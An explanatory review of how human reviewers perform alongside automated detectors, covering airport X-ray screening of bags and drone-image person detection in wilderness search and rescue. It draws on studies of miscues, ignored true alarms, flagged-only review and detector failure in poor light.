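Airports use software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags, so they know at once when a screener overlooks one. Breast screening programmes have to wait two years to learn what their readers miss. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre on security screening, these pictures and covert tests with real or dummy items raise the prevalence of prohibited items to about 2–4%. Alberdi and colleagues suggested something similar for mammography, adding fictitious cases to readers' normal work.

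A screener looks at an X-ray image of each bag, often taken from two angles, and either clears the bag or sends it to a second search, where a colleague tests it for traces of explosive or opens it. Many airports allow 15 seconds per image. An explosives detector analyzes the same image and draws a red box, called an alarm, around any area that might be explosive. In some countries the screener inspects the box and decides whether the alarm is correct. CASRA reports that in most countries an alarm automatically sends the bag to the second search.

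Screeners have to find guns and knives as well as explosives, but these detectors mark only explosives. Guns and knives are therefore uncued targets by design, and a box on a bag that holds a knife but no explosive is a miscue.

### Students searching for knives

In 2005, Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan studied miscues by having students look for knives in greyscale X-ray images of bags while a detector marked suspicious spots. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the marks helped, especially when they were highly reliable, but that students missed most of the knives when the mark was elsewhere in the bag. How much the misplaced marks hurt depends on how many of those knives students would have found without marks.

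*Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task* (Goh, 2005), a dissertation on the same kind of task, compared a green circle around the suspicious object with a green border around the whole image. The border indicated that the bag probably held a target but not where it was. People used the circle more sensibly than the border, and a more reliable detector improved their results with the circle but hardly at all with the border.

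When Goh then took the aid away, people who had used it did better than people who had never had it, and those who had used the more reliable circle gained the most. Eye tracking showed that people with the circle had spent longer looking at the targets, which may have taught them what to look for. A comparison of cued and uncued targets would not show this benefit of marks. The benefit probably doesn't extend to kinds of object that the detector never marks.

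### Professionals with a bomb detector

Huegli and colleagues asked whether trained screeners would make the same mistake with realistic colour images. They also looked at whether a bomb detector makes people miss guns and knives, rather than the earlier question of whether a mark makes people miss another target of the same kind.

The researchers recruited 112 cabin-baggage screeners at one international airport and tested them during working hours. They excluded seven for unusually low detection rates and six who had not completed all the images, leaving 99. After 66 practice images with feedback, each screener judged 534 bags, with 15 seconds for each. Of these, 64 held a bomb, 32 a gun, 32 a knife and 406 nothing prohibited. Screeners had to click on a target to report it, so, unlike in the British mammography trial, a right answer for the wrong reason could not count.

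The detector marked 48 of the 64 bombs (75%) and put a wrong box on 32 of the 470 bags without a bomb (7%). The researchers randomly assigned the screeners to three groups, which differed only in where the 32 wrong boxes fell.

| | Harmless-bag group | Miscue group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs correctly marked | 48 of 64 | 48 of 64 | 48 of 64 |
| Wrong boxes on harmless bags | 32 | 0 | 16 |
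| Wrong boxes on bags with a gun | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong boxes on bags with a knife | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Chance that a wrongly marked bag held a gun or knife | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Screeners knew that the detector raised false alarms and that some could fall on bags with a gun or knife, but they did not know how often each kind would occur.

The miscue group found about 8 percentage points fewer knives than the harmless-bag group (p = 0.04). The two groups did equally well on guns. The researchers had expected this because guns are larger than knives and vary less in shape.

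The mixed group makes this result harder to interpret. Only eight of its knives had a miscue, half as many as in the miscue group, but it did no better on knives. It also found fewer guns than the harmless-bag group (p = 0.02). Huegli and colleagues suggest that inconsistent errors are harder to handle. In the miscue group, a wrong box always meant there was a gun or knife elsewhere in the bag, so screeners may have learned to keep looking after dismissing one, whereas in the mixed group a wrong box meant this only half the time. The mixed group may also have had weaker screeners, since each group had only about 33 people.

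Every group worked with a detector, so the experiment can't show how many knives the screeners would have found unaided. The 8 points are the difference between bags with a box away from the knife and bags with a knife but no box.

The 8-point loss is also an average over all 32 knives, half of which had no miscue. If the whole loss came from the 16 miscued knives, the detection rate for those fell by about 16 points. Miscues would be much less common at a real checkpoint. A detector that puts a wrong box on 7% of bags would miscue about 7% of the knives, and screeners would miss about one more knife in every hundred. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, they would miss about three more. However, Huegli and colleagues expect each miscue to do more harm when prohibited items are rarer than in their experiment, where 24% of bags contained one.

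### Why a bomb detector can hide a knife

One explanation is that screeners stop searching too soon after a miscue. They examine the box, decide that its contents are harmless and clear the bag. Huegli and colleagues connect this to research on people who find one target and then miss a second in the same image. Those misses are more common when the two targets look different, as a knife and a block of explosive do.

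Another explanation is that the box draws the eye and leaves less attention for the rest of the bag. Laboratory studies show that conspicuous objects do this mostly in difficult searches, which would explain why the miscue group missed more knives but not more guns.

Response times did not differ significantly between the groups, either for bags with a gun or knife or for bags with nothing prohibited, so there was no sign of early quitting. But screeners could have searched less of the bag in the same time, as Drew's volunteers may have done in the letter search. Huegli and colleagues did not track eye movements, so they couldn't check this.

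In a questionnaire after the test, the three groups of screeners reported nearly identical trust in the detector, between 2.9 and 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. Huegli and colleagues think that screeners judged the detector by its record on bombs, which was the same in every group. The questionnaire would therefore not have revealed the drop in knife detection, and the same could happen with a drone detector that marks people but not the clues they leave behind.

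### Bombs that the detector left unmarked

The bomb results are the best evidence that professionals don't depend on the marks. The detector marked only 75% of the bombs, but the three groups found 93%, 92% and 90%. To do that, they must have found at least 60% to 72% of the 16 unmarked bombs, and more if they missed any marked ones.

An earlier experiment gives stronger evidence. Hügli (also spelled Huegli), Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners with simulated detectors of different quality, one of which marked only 21% of the bombs. According to CASRA, screeners found between 79% and 88% of the bombs across the experiment, so those with the weakest detector found at least 73% of the bombs it left unmarked.

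By contrast, the film readers of 2004 recalled only 21% of the unmarked cancers. The targets probably explain part of the difference. A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and wires, and screeners learn in training to recognise these parts. The cancers that the mammography software missed were often hard for people to see as well. Neither airport experiment shows that people would do as well with targets that are hard to see unaided.

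Huegli and colleagues interpret their 2025 data as evidence against complacency. Screeners accepted correct alarms far more often than wrong ones, and the miscue group was the least likely to accept a wrong box. The researchers argue that screeners can't become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct.

The evidence is convincing for errors of commission, since these screeners clearly didn't trust every box, but weaker for errors of omission. A screener can reject a box and still fail to search the rest of the bag, and the miscue group, which was best at rejecting wrong boxes, missed more knives than the group without miscues. The unmarked bombs are better evidence against complacency, at least for the targets the detector is meant to find.

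### How much of the bag people search

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of an image people search. Their 45 volunteers, who had no screening experience, saw each bag for a fifth of a second before the screen went grey. They could then see the image only through a small window that they moved with the mouse. The software recorded how much of the image they had uncovered before they answered.

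Half of the bags held a gun or knife. In one half of the experiment, an aid signaled whether each bag contained a threat, but not where it was. Across 120 bags, the aid raised 16 false alarms and missed two weapons, so it was right 85% of the time.

On bags without a weapon, volunteers with the aid stopped sooner and uncovered less of the image, though the effect was modest. People normally uncover more of a bag when it has no weapon, because finding a weapon ends the search. The difference was 22% of the screen without the aid and 18% with it. One volunteer never uncovered any part of a weapon-free bag while the aid was on.

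Searching less made some sense, because only two of the 46 bags that the aid called safe held a weapon. Two such bags per person are also too few to show whether the shorter searches hurt detection. Volunteers found about 90% of the weapons with or without the aid, although the aid correctly flagged 58 of the 60, so they overlooked or rejected some that it had flagged. Their false-alarm rate was also about 4 percentage points higher with the aid, which made their overall accuracy slightly worse (86.3% against 88.3%).

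Rieger and colleagues also varied the time limit. Volunteers with five seconds per bag had a detection rate about 9 percentage points lower than those with ten, and uncovered less of the weapon-free bags. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. Volunteers with five seconds detected weapons in that quarter at a rate about 5 percentage points higher than weapons elsewhere, while those with ten seconds found both equally often. The researchers expected the hurried volunteers to rely more on the aid, but found no evidence that they did.

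### True alarms that screeners ignored

Screeners in the 2020 experiment also had the opposite problem of disregarding the marks. They had to find guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. Bare explosives lack the parts that make a bomb recognisable and often look like a harmless lump of organic material. A passenger could carry one through the checkpoint and add the other parts later.

The researchers compared three detectors. One resembled the equipment then in use at airports, one had fewer false alarms but a lower hit rate, and one was the standard equipment switched on for an unpredictable quarter of the bags. The table shows how often each detector was right and how often screeners said that an image with an alarm contained a target.

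| Detector | Explosives marked | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right | Share of alarms that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

With the standard detector, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. CASRA finds it notable that screeners accepted alarms about as often as the alarms were right, but this match doesn't show whether they accepted the right ones. Perfect screeners would produce the same match, since they would accept every true alarm and reject every false one.

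In the notation of the first section, d is 0.86 and c is about 0.5. Even if screeners had found every bare explosive that the detector left unmarked, they would have found at most 0.86 × 0.5 + 0.14, or about 57%, of all bare explosives, while the detector alone marked 86%. Screeners therefore missed many of the explosives it had marked, although they were poor at finding bare explosives without help and had the most to gain from it.

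Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, because people who have seen many false alarms begin to ignore the true ones. Hügli and colleagues found it even though about one alarm in three was right. Judging by the figures in the table, about 9% of the images in their experiment contained an explosive, compared with 1–2% at a checkpoint, even counting simulated explosives. At the checkpoint rate, only 4–8% of the standard detector's alarms would be right, and screeners would have even more reason to doubt them.

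The screeners accepted true alarms more often than false ones. They cleared most of the false alarms, so they sent only slightly more harmless bags to a second search than they would have without a detector. That matters at a busy checkpoint, where searching a fifth of all bags by hand is impractical. But in clearing alarms, they also missed explosives.

Explaining the detector's errors to its users may not fix this. In *Some cues are more equal than others* (2020), Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues had 120 students use a detector that put a red box on suspicious objects to search bags for guns and knives. Half read that the software could flag a harmless object because it looked like a weapon. They took longer to answer but were no better at finding weapons than the other half.

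### Sending every alarmed bag to a second search

Hügli and Huegli's teams recommend taking the decision about alarms away from the screener. Either screeners would have clear instructions to send every alarmed bag to a second search, or the system would send it automatically. Screeners would still inspect every image for guns, knives and bombs. In the 2020 study, this advice applies when fewer than half of the alarms are correct, which would nearly always be the case at real prevalence.

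If the second search finds every explosive in the bags it receives, c rises to 1 and the formula becomes S = d + (1 − d) × u. For bare explosives and the standard detector, S would be at least 86%, compared with at most 57% when screeners judged the alarms on screen. The screener's inspection of unmarked bags can then only add to the total.

The drawback is the number of bags that would need testing. CASRA cites computer simulations in which a checkpoint could test about 5% of bags for traces of explosive without extra staff or longer queues. The standard detector in the 2020 experiment would send four times as many for testing. The 60% detector would meet the limit but leave far more explosives unmarked. Newer scanners based on computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image of the bag, may avoid this trade-off. In 2021 CASRA reported that airports and manufacturers thought these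 scanners might soon bring false alarms below 5%, and Huegli and colleagues put their hit rates at 80% or more.

A second search would protect against missed knives only if the searcher opened the bag. A test for traces of explosive wouldn't detect a knife, so a bag with a miscue could pass the test with the knife still inside. Screeners might also look less carefully at an image if they know the bag will be searched again anyway, much as readers may search less when they know marks will follow. Neither airport experiment tested the recommended procedure, so it is unclear whether this would happen.

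### Hiding the images that the detector judges safe

Another way to save screeners' time is to show them only the bags that the detector flags. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, included this method, called flagged-only review, in a simulation of subway security. The volunteers, 21 graduate students at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had nine seconds to search each X-ray image of a bag for knives, guns, scissors and cutters. One of these items appeared in 30% of the images.

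Each student checked 100 images with each of three versions of the system. The simple alarm labelled every image "Danger" or "Safe". The graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images on which the detector was less certain. The third version gave the same verdicts as the simple alarm but hid the "Safe" images, so students checked only those labelled "Danger". Each student worked at a single level of detector accuracy, either 70%, 80% or 90%, and knew which.

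Zhou does not report how many forbidden items students missed in any of these conditions. The paper does give the number that the detector was set to miss, and a team using the hidden-image version would miss at least that many.

| Detector's share of correct verdicts | Images hidden, per 100 | Images left to check | Forbidden items hidden, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58 | 42 | 9 |
| 80% | 62 | 38 | 6 |
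| 90% | 66 | 34 | 3 |

Any items students overlooked among the "Danger" images would add to these misses. Zhou left the hidden-image version out of the performance analysis because hiding images changes the decisions people have to make.

For the other two versions, Zhou reports d′, a measure of how well a person or detector tells images with a target from images without one. With the simple alarm, students' d′ was about 1.8, 2.4 and 2.8 at the three levels, compared with 1.05, 1.68 and 2.56 for the detector alone. If students made errors at the same rate on images with and without a forbidden item, these figures mean they missed roughly 6, 4 and 2 items per 100 images, fewer than the 9, 6 and 3 that the hidden-image version would miss before anyone looked. Students added less as the detector improved, but seeing all the images still seemed to help at 90%.

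The graded alarm did not always help. At 90%, students using it had a d′ of 1.87, well below the detector's own score. On the same assumption, they missed about 5 items per 100 images. Zhou suggests that the extra labels confused people when the detector was nearly always right.

All of these estimates come from six students per level. Zhou analysed 18 of the 21 students but explains only one of the three exclusions, that of a student whose accuracy was below the detector's. Removing people for that reason makes the human contribution look larger. The online abstract of *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* reports a significant overall difference between the simple and graded alarms, but the full paper does not report one.

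Zhou recommends either the simple alarm or hidden images when the detector is highly reliable, but the evidence for hiding images is what students said about it. Students with the 70% detector found it unacceptable and wanted to check every "Safe" image themselves. Those with the 90% detector rated the hidden-image version highest on all five measures of trust, although only one of those differences was statistically significant. They were willing to leave the "Safe" images to the detector, even though those images contained a tenth of the forbidden items.

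## What people, detectors and the two together miss in drone search images

The students in the Tsinghua experiment knew their detector's accuracy before they agreed to leave the "Safe" images to it. Rescue teams seldom know how accurate theirs is where they are searching, because a drone detector's published accuracy comes from test photographs taken elsewhere. To work out what a team loses by relying on the detector's marks, a researcher has to know what people find without them, what the detector finds on the same images, and what people find with them.

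### Croatian rescuers and a detector on staged searches

Croatian Mountain Rescue Service drones photograph the ground every four seconds during a search and bring back more than 2,000 images a day. Members examine the images at the base, at home and in the field. In the summer of 2020, more than 340 rescuers with six drones spent ten days looking for a Polish man on Mount Biokovo and did not find him.

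Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues (2020), in *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS* (unmanned aircraft systems, or drones), compared the service's experts with a neural network that marks likely people. They staged searches in which people playing the lost person carried GPS locators, so the researchers knew where each one was. The drones flew 50 metres above the ground, and many of the images showed nobody, as in a real search. The researchers based clothes, poses and hiding places on rescue statistics, which cover frightened children who hide, older people in dark clothes who sit down in the shade, and hunters in camouflage.

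The experts examined raw images and images already marked by the detector. The detector found a larger share of the people than an expert did, and the experts were more accurate with the marked images.

This supports the use of marks, but it doesn't show how marks affect reviewers' chances of finding the people the detector missed. Accuracy can rise because reviewers find more people or because they reject more false marks. In the British mammography trial, readers did slightly better overall with marks but worse on uncued cancers.

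A higher hit rate for the detector also doesn't show whether it and the experts missed the same people. Suppose that a detector finds 85 of 100 people and a rescuer working alone finds 75. Opening the unflagged frames adds nobody if the rescuer's 75 are all among the detector's 85, but the two together could find all 100 if the rescuer's 75 include the 15 that the detector missed. Reviewing only the flagged frames can find at most 85 in either case, so the number of people missed by skipping the other frames depends on this overlap.

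Gotovac and colleagues give reasons to expect people and detectors to miss different things, though they are arguments rather than counts of misses. A person's attention fades over hundreds of images, which doesn't happen to a detector. An experienced rescuer will probably spot a person or a clue in terrain the detector wasn't trained on. Some people are so well hidden that both will miss them.

The comparison also has to include false marks. The same group, based at the University of Split, had already tested three detectors on HERIDAL, its own set of aerial photographs of people in wild country. *AegisBench*, an audit of drone detectors (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), reports that HERIDAL's test set holds 337 people in 101 photographs. The last column of the table follows from those figures.

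| Detector | Share of people found | Share of marks on a person | False marks per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method that groups similar pixels | 74.7% | 18.7% | about 11 |
| Faster R-CNN, a standard neural network | 85.0% | 58.1% | about 2 |
| Network that checks only conspicuous patches | 88.9% | 34.8% | about 6 |

All these test photographs show at least one person. If empty photographs get false marks at the same rate, even the detector with two false marks per photograph would flag most of a day's photographs, and opening only the flagged ones would save little work. A team can raise the detector's confidence threshold so that it flags fewer photographs, but it will then miss more people.

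### Trained crews in Norway

*Beyond Platform Type* (Nilsen, Størdal and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives some idea of what trained crews find largely without a detector. It reports a field experiment in Norway in October 2024, in which six helicopter crews and six drone teams searched three areas for volunteers who stayed still. Each area held five or six volunteers at a time, and the crews did not know how many. In 48 sorties they had 251 chances to find someone.

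| Average share of people found | Open pasture | Mixed woodland | Dense spruce forest | All sorties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopters | 83% | 94% | 71% | 83% |
| Drones | 93% | 96% | 73% | 86% |

The difference between helicopters and drones was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for vegetation. Crews found everyone in just over half of the sorties and at least one person in each of the others.

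People who inspect stored photographs would probably do worse than these crews. Nearly all of the crews searched live with thermal cameras, in cool weather that made a warm body stand out, and a crew in the air can look again at a doubtful spot. The volunteers wore a plain coloured T-shirt and hat as their outer layer. There were at least five of them in an area of 0.1 to 0.6 square kilometres, while a real search usually has one target or a small group. The only crew that searched by eye alone found over 20 percentage points fewer people than the others, although it flew only four sorties. One drone team also had an operator who ran person-detection software, so the drone figures include some computer-aided searching.

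Even under these conditions, crews missed more than a quarter of the people in dense forest. Opening every frame can't find a person whom the canopy hides in all of them, and a detector working on the same pictures would probably miss many of the same people.

### The search for Patricia Wu-Murad

Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, disappeared on a mountain trail in southern Nara, Japan, on April 10, 2023. The authorities ended their search after three days, and her family brought in private teams from the United States. Their drones collected 98.9 gigabytes of photographs and video in about three weeks. In May the family asked the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue for help. Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, describe what they did with the images. (SAR stands for search and rescue.)

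They took two frames from each second of video, which with the photographs made 18,759 images. They judged it impractical to inspect all of these by eye, so they ran detectors and opened only the frames the detectors flagged.

One detector looks for pixels whose colour is unusual for the image. It finds some in almost every picture, so Manzini and Murphy kept only the images with one to four sizeable clusters. That left 5,234 images, none of which contained anything worth passing to the search teams. The other detector, a neural network trained on HERIDAL, flagged 1,522 images in a first version and 1,377 after more training. The researchers passed four of these images to the teams.

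The three sets of flagged images contain at most 8,133 different images, so the researchers left at least 10,626 unopened, or 57% of the total. The private teams had also inspected imagery by eye and used commercial software that picks out colours.

Wu-Murad was still missing when the researchers published. Nobody knows whether she appears in any of the images, so the case doesn't show that a detector or a person missed her.

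The neural network routinely failed to mark members of the search teams who appeared in the imagery, while it often marked rocks, bushes and branches. Counting how many of these searchers a detector marks would be an easy way to estimate its sensitivity during a real search, because the team knows who they are. The estimate would probably be too high, since a searcher is usually upright and in the open, and a lost person may be neither.

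On HERIDAL's test photographs, the better-trained version found 84% of the people by one scoring rule and 91% by another, about as good as any published detector. The first version, which the researchers ran in a hurry to give the search teams something, found only 54% or 61%, depending on the rule. The researchers measured these scores after the search had ended, so during the search nobody knew that the first version missed about four in ten people, or more, even on the kind of photograph it had learned from.

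### Why the images suited the detectors badly

In a second paper, *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue*, Murphy and Manzini (2023) attribute much of the gap to how the teams flew their drones. The average person in HERIDAL fills a square about 64 pixels wide, and the camera points straight down. The Wu-Murad pictures were taken from many heights, over steep ground, at different times of day, and often at a slant. People in them could be much larger or smaller than anyone in the training photographs, and a detector trained on views from above may not recognise somebody from the side. Dense trees also covered much of the area.

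Manzini and Murphy point out that the people in the usual training datasets often wear bright, clean clothes, stand in the open or on a trail, and sometimes hold the drone's controller, whereas searchers tend to find missing people covered in mud and dirt, in shelter or on lower ground. The researchers presumed that Wu-Murad was injured, so she might not have had the outline of a standing or walking person.

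Murphy and Manzini counted only three real searches that had used such detectors, one of which found the missing person. Niedzielski, Jurecka and colleagues (2021) describe that search, in southeastern Poland, in *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System*. Software called SARUAV processed 782 photographs and located the man after about four and a half hours. Processing the 121 photographs from the flight over him, including a human check of the marks, took under six minutes. He was walking in open ground, in a normal posture, and the camera was pointing almost straight down, so this success is little evidence of how well the software would detect a person lying under a tree.

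Murphy and Manzini recommend that teams photograph the whole area from a constant height, straight down and around midday, when shadows are short. They also suggest that neighbouring images overlap by 60%, so that every point on the ground appears in at least two. A reviewer or detector that misses a person in one frame may then find them in the next, which shows them from a slightly different angle. The second frame helps less than an independent look would, because the light, clothing and obstruction are usually much the same.

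Rescuers call searching drone images by eye "squinting", and Murphy and Manzini write that tired squinters may miss objects or fail to examine the whole image. In the laboratory searches, marks encouraged people to leave parts of the image unexamined, so a detector may make this problem worse in images where the missing person is away from its marks.

### Backpacks, clothing and tracks

Searchers also look for things a missing person has left behind. A backpack or a jacket can move a search to the right valley, and the Croatian rescuers check their images for these as well as for people. Most drone detectors mark only people. According to Manzini and Murphy, the datasets frequently leave out backpacks, clothing and other signs of human activity. Some datasets deliberately include them as examples of what the detector should ignore.

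A backpack is an uncued target for such a detector, however clearly it shows in the picture. A frame with a lone backpack will normally not be flagged, so nobody will see it if people review only flagged frames. If people look at every frame, they may still miss the backpack when the detector has boxed something else, as airport screeners missed a knife when a bomb detector's box was on the wrong part of a bag. None of the drone studies here measured this effect, and a footprint among rocks is harder to notice than a knife.

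A colour-based detector can mark a bright jacket without being trained on jackets. But it also marks everything else of an unusual colour, and it will do badly with a brown pack or anything covered in mud. Running one alongside a person detector covers more kinds of target but leaves many more frames to open. In the Wu-Murad search, the colour-based detector flagged nearly four times as many images as the better-trained neural network.

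### Detectors in poor light

Bad weather and darkness are often the reason for a search, but the standard test photographs come from clear, calm days. In a preprint, Vinaykumar and Kamasani of Flower Mound High School in Texas tested how this difference affects three detectors of quite different design. They altered the test photographs from HERIDAL and SARD, a set of video frames of actors playing injured or lost people, to imitate nine conditions such as smoke, dust, rain, glare and low light, each at three levels of severity.

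Each detector kept the confidence threshold set on clear images, because a team in the field wouldn't know how to adjust it. The table shows the share of people that each detector found in HERIDAL's photographs as the light faded.

| Light left in the image | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 74.5% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| One third | 45.1% | 4.7% | 0% |
| About 13% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |
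| About 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row simulates a dim dusk, not night. At this light level, all three detectors also found none of the 1,097 people in SARD. The detectors' ranking in clear light did not predict their ranking in dim light, and the one that was best in full light failed first.

A lower threshold would not have helped. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also calculated a score that covers every possible threshold. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was about 0.8 to 0.9 in clear light and no higher than 0.01 at the darkest level.

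Because the darkness was artificial, the researchers also ran one detector on 300 real night photographs from another dataset, where it found 2 of the 759 people. Darkness may explain only part of this failure, because the photographs showed city scenes with street lighting, unlike anything in the detector's training, and there was no daytime version to compare. Training the detectors on moderately darkened images helped somewhat with the artificial darkness. The retrained detectors found 6% to 19% of the people in SARD at the darkest level, which was not included in their training. On the real night photographs, the same detector found 4 of the 759 people after retraining.

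Other conditions reduced detection less. The three detectors found 15% to 41% of the people in HERIDAL in thick smoke, and 7% to 10% in thick dust. Heavy rain reduced detection to almost nothing on HERIDAL and hardly at all on SARD, but the simulated streaks were much longer relative to the people in HERIDAL than in SARD, so these results are weak evidence about real rain. Vinaykumar and Kamasani applied one condition at a time and did not match the severity levels to any real disaster.

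### A frame without marks when the detector has failed

Reviewers can notice some detector failures but not others. Strong glare on SARD's images cut the share of people that Faster R-CNN found from 88% to 63% and raised the number of false marks from 33 to 655, so a reviewer would soon notice that something was wrong. In low light, most of the marks disappear. The few that remain are mostly in the right place, so nothing on the screen looks like an error, and a frame in which the detector misses everyone looks the same as a frame with nobody in it.

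This is the drone equivalent of the unmarked cancers that British film readers missed in 2004, when they did not know that the detector had got worse. Some of them liked having fewer marks, and a search team may also like the uncluttered screen it gets when its detector stops working at dusk.

In the first section's example of 1,000 images, one unmarked image in 351 contained a target. If the targets are people and the detector marks nothing at dusk, every frame is unmarked and one in 100 contains someone. A reviewer who assumes an unmarked frame is as likely to be empty as it would be in daylight underestimates the chance that it contains a person by a factor of three and a half. A team that reviews only flagged frames would have none to open and would find nobody.

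Many of the mammogram cancers that the software missed in 2004 were also hard for people to see, which limited how much harm the missing marks could do. A person in a dim photograph, however, may be easier for a rescuer to find than for a detector. At one third of the light, Faster R-CNN still found 45% of the people in photographs where RT-DETR found none, so those people were still detectable. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test human reviewers. If rescuers can find many of the people that a detector misses in poor light, u₀ is high, and a team that takes a missing mark to mean nobody is there has more to lose than the film readers did.

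Their main remedy is to stop relying on the reviewer to notice when it is too dark for the detector. A drone can measure the light around it, so the system can warn the team to search by other means, such as a thermal camera. They also want vendors to publish sensitivity separately for night, smoke, dust, flood water and rain, at the threshold the system will use in flight. Neither measure helps when the detector misses someone in good light because they are lying under a bush.

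### People working with drone alerts

Other experiments have tested people on a simulated drone system that raises alerts. They show how operators treat the detector's marks, but not how many unflagged people operators overlook.

In an online experiment at Aalborg University in Denmark, eight people, five of whom worked for the Danish Emergency Management Agency, watched five simulated drones move across a map. Alerts appeared along the drones' routes at 6 or 14 a minute. Each alert opened a photograph with a red box around a person, a piece of clothing or some rubbish, next to a description of the missing person. Participants could mark the spot for inspection or ignore it.

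Participants answered faster when alerts came faster, in 3.2 seconds on average compared with 4.3, without making significantly more errors. They ignored 77% of all alerts and 48% of those the researchers thought deserved inspection. The instructions had stressed that each inspection would take searchers away from other work, which may have made participants ignore more alerts. The researchers had also judged which alerts deserved inspection by looking at the pictures themselves. Half of the alerts explained the detection by giving the type of object, its colours and the detector's confidence. All eight participants preferred these alerts, but they were no faster or more accurate with them.

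Every photograph in this experiment had a box on the object in question, so there were no unflagged people to miss. The experiment therefore gives a rough value for c, the share of cued targets that a person accepts, but not for u (both are defined in the first section). A value of about one half for c is still worrying. It is similar to the result for airport screeners, who ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives.

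*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete simulation, in which one operator supervised six drones over a town for 20 minutes, with 18 to 20 targets in the area. A neural network examined each drone's pictures. When the network's confidence was high, the drone stopped and sent the operator an alert to approve or reject. When its confidence was lower, the drone looked again first.

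Barr and colleagues gave operators this power of approval because detectors make so many mistakes, and they cite the Wu-Murad search as evidence. But approval can only remove false alerts, not find a person the detector missed. To find those people, operators could lower the confidence the detector needed to raise an alert, or watch the live pictures and report a target themselves.

The study tested software that advised operators on what to do next. With its advice, they found 20% more targets (one-sided p = 0.04) and the drones covered 26% more ground. They also changed search settings such as confidence thresholds and altitude about three times as often. The target count does not separate targets with an alert from those without. The extra ground alone could account for the whole gain, since 20% more targets on 26% more ground is slightly fewer targets per unit area. That small drop could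 easily be chance, but the higher total is consistent with operators looking no harder, or less hard, at the images without alerts.

The newest of these experiments, reported in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues, 2026), had seven people monitor a simulated drone on a triage mission to sort casualties by urgency. They did this for about five minutes with ordinary displays and again with an AI assistant that summarised the mission and suggested what to do. With the assistant, average ratings on a 1-to-5 scale fell from 2.3 to 1.4 for mental demand and from 2.9 to 1.9 for frustration. Participants rated their trust in it at 4.64 out of 5. The experiment did not measure hits or misses.

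Saha and colleagues count the lower workload and high trust as successes, but warn that seven people are too few for firm conclusions. These ratings are ambiguous for a search, because people would feel less burdened if the assistant did its part well, but also if they had stopped checking what it left out. Airport screeners reported the same trust in their detector whether or not its misplaced boxes were making them miss knives, so trust ratings can't replace a count of misses.

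### How to count the people who go unseen

The Croatian comparison comes closest to a direct measurement, because experts saw images both with and without marks and the researchers knew where every person was. From such a study, a search team needs the experts' hit rate, with and without marks, on the people the detector did not mark. Overall accuracy on the marked images doesn't provide that rate.

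Researchers could measure this with existing photographs. HERIDAL records the position of every person, so they could run a detector on its images and sort the people into cued, miscued and unmarked. Rescuers would search the images twice, some weeks apart, once with the marks and once without, and half of them would start with the marks. Most of the images should be empty, as in a real search, so researchers would need to add many photographs of the same terrain without people. The drop in the hit rate on unmarked people when the marks are shown would be u₀ − u, the quantity that the British researchers struggled to estimate from two different groups of readers.

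Another group could open only the flagged frames, to test whether they find more of the people there than colleagues who are tired from searching every image. Vinaykumar and Kamasani have also released the program that darkens the photographs, so the same rescuers could search the dim versions to show how many people they still find when it is too dark for the detector to mark anyone.

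## Four ways to review 8,000 drone images

Until someone runs such an experiment, a search team must choose its procedure using assumed numbers. Robin Murphy and Thomas Manzini, who examined the Wu-Murad images, give an example in The African Mirror's *Why drones and AI can’t quickly find missing flood victims, yet*. One 20-minute flight can produce over 800 high-resolution images, so ten flights can produce over 8,000. At 10 seconds per image, one person would need more than 22 hours to review them.

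Suppose a detector flags 400 of the 8,000 frames. One person can open those in about 67 minutes, and the team then has to decide what to do with the other 7,600.

### How search software presents its findings

Much of the software that rescuers use shows them only the flagged images. One example is ADIAT, a free program that the Texas rescue group TEXSAR offers on its website. According to ADIAT's *User Guide* (2025), the user picks a detection method, such as a colour range or a neural network that recognises people from the air. A viewer then shows the images that contain "areas of interest" and circles each one. The "next" button skips every image without a circle. The program can warn the user when an image has unusually many circles, but the guide describes no warning for when a detector marks almost nothing, which is how detectors fail in dim light.

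SARUAV, the software used in the Polish rescue, groups its marks by place. The analyst sees a map with a yellow pin wherever the software found something like a person, and a list of the photographs for each pin. Niedzielski and colleagues report that the software suggested 81 places in 782 photographs and that the analyst checked them in just over six minutes, or under five seconds per place.

Mountain Rescue England & Wales uses MRMap, software written by its volunteers that flags unusual colours. *How drones support mountain search and rescue teams* (O'Neill, 2024) reports that a team can search a 500-metre square with it in 15 to 20 minutes. In Glencoe in late 2023, MRMap flagged an anomaly in the images from the first flight. Nobody could tell from the image what it was, so the team sent a second drone and found the body of a walker whom a ten-day search had missed.

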